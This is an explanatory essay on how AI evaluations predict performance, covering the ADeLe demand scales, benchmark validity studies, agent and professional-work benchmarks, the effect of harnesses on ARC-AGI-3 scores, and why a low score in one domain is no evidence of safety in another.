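*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It predicts whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly, even if the question comes from a benchmark the model has never been tested on.

ADeLe begins by scoring each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 dimensions. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think. Five are areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two are how unusual the question is and how much work it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. If ten easy sums are marked as one question, for example, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the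 time. ADeLe also scores, from 0 to 100, how hard the answer is to guess.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, so nearly everyone at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgement and leave calibration on real people to later work. One of their examples fits this rule badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean about one person in 1,000 could answer it, but most children pass the test by about the age of five.

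OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions, since there were too many to score by hand. It used written descriptions and three sample questions for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where scores above 0.7 count as good. This is evidence that GPT-4o applies the descriptions as the researchers do, but not that the descriptions capture what makes a question hard for a machine.

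### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Evaluators can also use the demand scores to check a benchmark's construct validity. If a benchmark is meant to measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues expect its questions to demand that ability at many levels (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1). They also expect a mean below 2 on every dimension the benchmark is not meant to measure.

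No benchmark did well on both counts. A set of civil service exam questions is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but only its demands for applied and social science knowledge varied enough to qualify. MedCalcBench is presented as a test of medical calculation, but it mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long patient record. In a later essay, the ADeLe Team scored 14 benchmarks by dividing the number of dimensions that each was both said to measure and did measure by the number that met at least one of those conditions. The best, SciBench, scored 40%, and nine scored zero.

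A benchmark can score zero on this check and still require the ability it is meant to test. One made up entirely of hard logic puzzles would fail the check because its logic demands would hardly vary. Its results couldn't show where between easy and hard a model starts to fail.

### A model's ability profile

To build a profile, evaluators run a model on the scored questions and analyze one dimension at a time. For logical reasoning at level 3, they keep only the questions that demand level 3 logic and no more than level 3 of anything else, so that a failure is unlikely to have another cause. They record the share the model gets right, do the same at the other levels, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

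An ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains, as a percentage score does. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions in the natural science set correctly, which gave it an ability score of 4.3. If the evaluators added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its percentage would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues give a partial profile of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 and compare it with a typical question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The last row is an invented question with demands like those they describe for the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems.

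| | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning | Inductive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K question | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Olympiad question | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The model's abilities are far above the demands of the school question and close to those of the olympiad question. To turn the gaps into rough probabilities, suppose that the chance of meeting a demand *d* with an ability *a* is

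1 / (1 + *e*^(−2(*a* − *d*)))

and that the model has to meet all three demands independently. For the school question, the three chances are all above 99%, and so is their product. For the olympiad question they are 27%, 65% and 60%, which multiply to about 10%. The model actually scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard olympiad problems. The 2 in the formula is an assumption that sets how steeply success falls, and the sum ignores the other 15 dimensions, so only the large difference between the two questions deserves any weight.

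The profile also helps estimate how a change in ability would affect performance. If the model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, the same formula would give it an 88% chance of answering the school question correctly, and at 1 the chance would be 12%.

A profile can also explain results that look contradictory. The same model scored 61.8% on the easier OlymMATH problems and 59.1% on GPQA, whose questions need less reasoning but a lot of scientific knowledge. Larger models had higher knowledge abilities, while reasoning models, even small ones, gained most in logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. People who argue about whether language models can reason have often cited tests that demand very different amounts of reasoning.

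### Predicting answers to new questions

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, for each of 15 language models. Each forest takes a question's 19 numbers and outputs the probability that the model answers correctly. It learns directly from which questions the model got right and wrong, without using the model's ability profile.

They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the forest gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a prediction based only on the model's average score, because it gives every question the same probability.

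| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from tasks held back from training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from benchmarks held back from training | 0.75 | 4 points |

An AUROC of 0.84 means that the forest puts about one pair in six in the wrong order, not that 84% of its predictions are correct. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it misorders one pair in four. That is still useful, and the forest beat two predictors that used the question text. On unfamiliar tasks, a fine-tuned language model scored 0.79 and a simpler method based on word meanings scored 0.74. The fine-tuned model needed about 300 hours on a graphics card, while the forest took about four seconds on a laptop once GPT-4o had scored the questions.

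Haulage firms and hospitals would have more trouble because they can't leave out their awkward cases. To get clear right and wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that need long replies, then dropped about 27% of the questions they had collected, mostly because the correct answer was doubtful or two graders disagreed. The battery also has few questions at level 5, so estimates of the highest abilities are extrapolated. All 15 models date from before the paper's first version appeared in March 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have come out since.

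Every system in the study is a language model. Zhou and colleagues expect the method to extend to other kinds of AI, but nobody has shown that these scales would predict what a planner or a chess engine can do. They may not, because the levels depend on how many people could answer a question. A planner's success depends largely on how many states it has to search, and a puzzle that most people can't solve can have very few states.

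Within language models, ADeLe has one clear advantage over a general factor. A factor comes from differences between models, so it can't show an ability that all models of a generation have or all lack. The ADeLe Team argues that this is one reason studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's answers, so it doesn't change when somebody releases another model.

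### Commonsense benchmarks

Predictive validity is easier to test than construct validity, because evaluators can give the same models two sets of tasks and compare the results. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* for four popular tests of common sense, including Physical IQA, in which a model chooses between two answers about how people use everyday objects. They ran 23 open models from six families on these tests, on repaired versions of them, and on eight other tasks that also depend on unstated knowledge. The eight included recognising sarcasm, working out what a character wrongly believes (False Beliefs) and following physical events through a story (TRIP).

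Benchmark scores predicted performance on False Beliefs and TRIP well, but on most of the other tasks poorly or inconsistently. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on another task shared at most about one model. The 23 models moved an average of six places between the two rankings, compared with about 7.7 if the rankings were unrelated, so a firm that chose its model by a commonsense score would have done little better than picking at random.

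Even the good predictions might reflect a model's general quality rather than its common sense. To test whether the commonsense benchmarks had incremental validity, meaning that they added information beyond what evaluators already know, Gevers and Daelemans removed the effects of model size, model family and scores on three tests of other things, such as grammar and science. No correlation between a commonsense benchmark and any of the eight tasks then remained statistically significant.

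That is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it sounds. Accounting for six families, size and the control scores takes at least seven variables. With only 23 models, a single correlation would then have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many pairs. Some estimates stayed large but were too uncertain to be significant.

The benchmarks did better in a second analysis. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones. Adding the commonsense scores to size and the control scores raised *R*² from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. It stayed below zero for sarcasm and one other task. Commonsense scores therefore help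 somewhat in predicting how unfamiliar model families will perform, but only on particular tasks.

The benchmarks' labels did not indicate which tasks their scores would predict. Overall, tests of social or physical common sense correlated less with tasks of the same kind than with tasks of the other kind. Repairing the tests did not help either. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, correlated at 0.88 with the False Beliefs task, while a version with reworded sentences correlated at 0.35. The rewording may have made WinoGrande a fairer test of language understanding, but it made the scores less useful for predicting that task.

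### From exam questions to agents

Agents have to choose an action, see what happens and adjust, which exam questions don't require. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' scores just after pretraining on standard tests of general knowledge, short programs and school mathematics with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has agents repair faults in real software. All three tests correlated only weakly with software repair. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge test, MMLU, but their finished versions differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

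This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but the two comparisons cover different ranges of models, and Epoch's included models released years apart. When every model scores between 86 and 88 on a test, the test barely distinguishes between them, and a two-point gap can be noise. The models Qin and colleagues compared also went through further training between the two measurements. Developers do that training differently, so some of the 30 points may come from that training, whose effects a test of the unfinished model could not have detected.

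Qin and colleagues addressed this by making the questions more like the tasks agents perform. They cut off successful attempts at software and research tasks partway and asked the model to choose the next step or write the next command. Other questions asked it to find the faulty lines in a program. They report that scores on these questions track later performance as an agent much more closely than standard test scores do. Multiple-choice questions still don't test whether an agent can notice a wrong step and recover from it.

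### Professional work

Most users want evaluations to predict how well an AI system will do paid work. GDPval, the most common proxy for such work, covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare documents and spreadsheets made by a model with those made by human experts, without knowing which is which.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) tests how well cheaper, artificial benchmarks for individual occupations predict GDPval scores for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67. The artificial benchmarks did as well as general benchmarks or better in most comparisons, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.67 is high enough to suggest which occupations to investigate first, but it leaves more than half of the variation in rank unexplained, so these benchmarks can't replace testing the occupation itself.

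Zhu's tests gave conflicting results on whether benchmarks like GDPval measure something distinct. After adjustment for date, though, GDPval had a loading of 0.13 on the factor shared by the academic knowledge tests and 0.84 on the factor it shared with agent tasks. An exam score is therefore probably a worse guide to GDPval performance than a score on another test that requires the model to produce a piece of work.

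In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) raise a similar doubt about tests of abstract reasoning. They compared models' scores on the first two ARC benchmarks with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and on tests of tasks such as picking names out of a text. Models that did better on ARC did not reliably do better on the other measures. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the comparison consists of plotted trends, and votes for a pleasing answer do not measure useful work either.

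GDPval also covers only part of a job. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that only five cases per occupation are public and that each covers a small part of the work. Each case comes with everything needed to complete it, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. None of these studies compares how models rank on the benchmark with the share of paid jobs on which clients accepted their work, which would be a stronger test.

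AI agents score much lower on longer, more realistic tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes over 1,000 tasks built with more than 250 industry experts. On the hardest tier, agents fully completed less than 1% of tasks on average. The paper argues that good benchmark results have not led to much economic use in many professions because benchmarks lack such tasks.

The 1% also depends on the scoring rule. If a task has 20 independent requirements and an agent meets each one 80% of the time, it will meet all 20 only about 1% of the time. Whether the 80% or the 1% matters more depends on whether a person will check the result. Other benchmarks use different scoring rules. According to *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on whether the model or its harness matters more for everyday tasks, MKA marks 200 professional tasks against 14,284 separate criteria, about 71 for each task. APEX-Agents reports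 Pass⁸, the chance that an agent succeeds eight times in a row. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would score only 43% on that measure.

### The effect of the harness

People use a model as part of a system, and the harness can change the model's score more than the model's own settings do. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize reported that it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. In the harness that preserves its reasoning between requests, and at a lower reasoning setting, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

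According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and worked about 3.7 times as fast in the second one. The standard harness probably made the model work out the same rules repeatedly.

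News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. This comparison gives a gap of 92 points, but the gap was 55 points when both models used the standard harness. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the reported gap came from changing the harness.

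Which score to use depends on the purpose. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, so its score is suited to comparing companies. The other harness is specific to OpenAI (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*), and its score is the better guide for a customer who will run Astra through OpenAI's own software. To find out how much of an improvement comes from the model, evaluators need to run both models in both harnesses, as Fichte and colleagues did when they ran old and new solvers on old and new computers.

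### Testing for a particular use

The haulage firm should therefore test complete systems on its own routes. It could try a planner and a language model on 300 past days of deliveries, running the language model in the software its dispatchers would use. If a system makes no serious mistake in *n* independent trials, the firm can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 days. Thirty days without a serious mistake would rule out only rates above about 10%. A system that could cause a fatal accident needs far more trials than one that could only delay a parcel.

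The firm would still learn little about unusual days from those 300, so the test also has to include cases unlike the system's training data, or unlike the problems its builders had in mind. Those cases depend on the technique. For the language model, they might be routes with invented place names, customers' requests in untidy English, and deliveries made after its training ended. The invented names won't affect the planner, but it may run out of memory on a fleet twice the usual size. If the firm also uses a tree ensemble to estimate driving times, it should hold out the most recent months, or a whole region, because random rows would test the ensemble only under familiar conditions.

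Anyone who publishes such results should report the technique, the model's version and reasoning setting, the harness, any tools and the number of attempts allowed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* provides some of this information by listing ordinary language models, reasoning systems and small purpose-built competition entries separately. Readers can then see that a competition entry's score on coloured grids comes from a program built for that task, and will not expect the program to do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

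### Weakness in one domain and safety in another

Evaluators also use tests to decide whether a system is too weak to be dangerous, but a low score in an unrelated domain is no evidence of that. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires working out the rules of games without instructions. The same model scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, a test of computer security skills, according to OpenAI figures reported by the programmer Simon Willison. Finding a software flaw draws on knowledge of code, which language models have in abundance, but working out a game's rules does not.

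Good performance on professional tasks is not evidence of safe behaviour. Of the seven sets of professional tasks that *ShellBench* compares, only AutomationBench includes a safety component. It plants misleading records and business rules in 600 office workflows, and a program checks the final state of each one.

Even in the dangerous domain itself, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. An agent that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, but one that fails may only have had a poor harness. Someone who wants to misuse the model could build a better one, and on ARC-AGI-3 a better harness raised the score by 37 points. Evaluators who want to call a system safe in some domain therefore have to test it in that domain, with the best harness and tools they can build and with many attempts, and publish how much effort they made.
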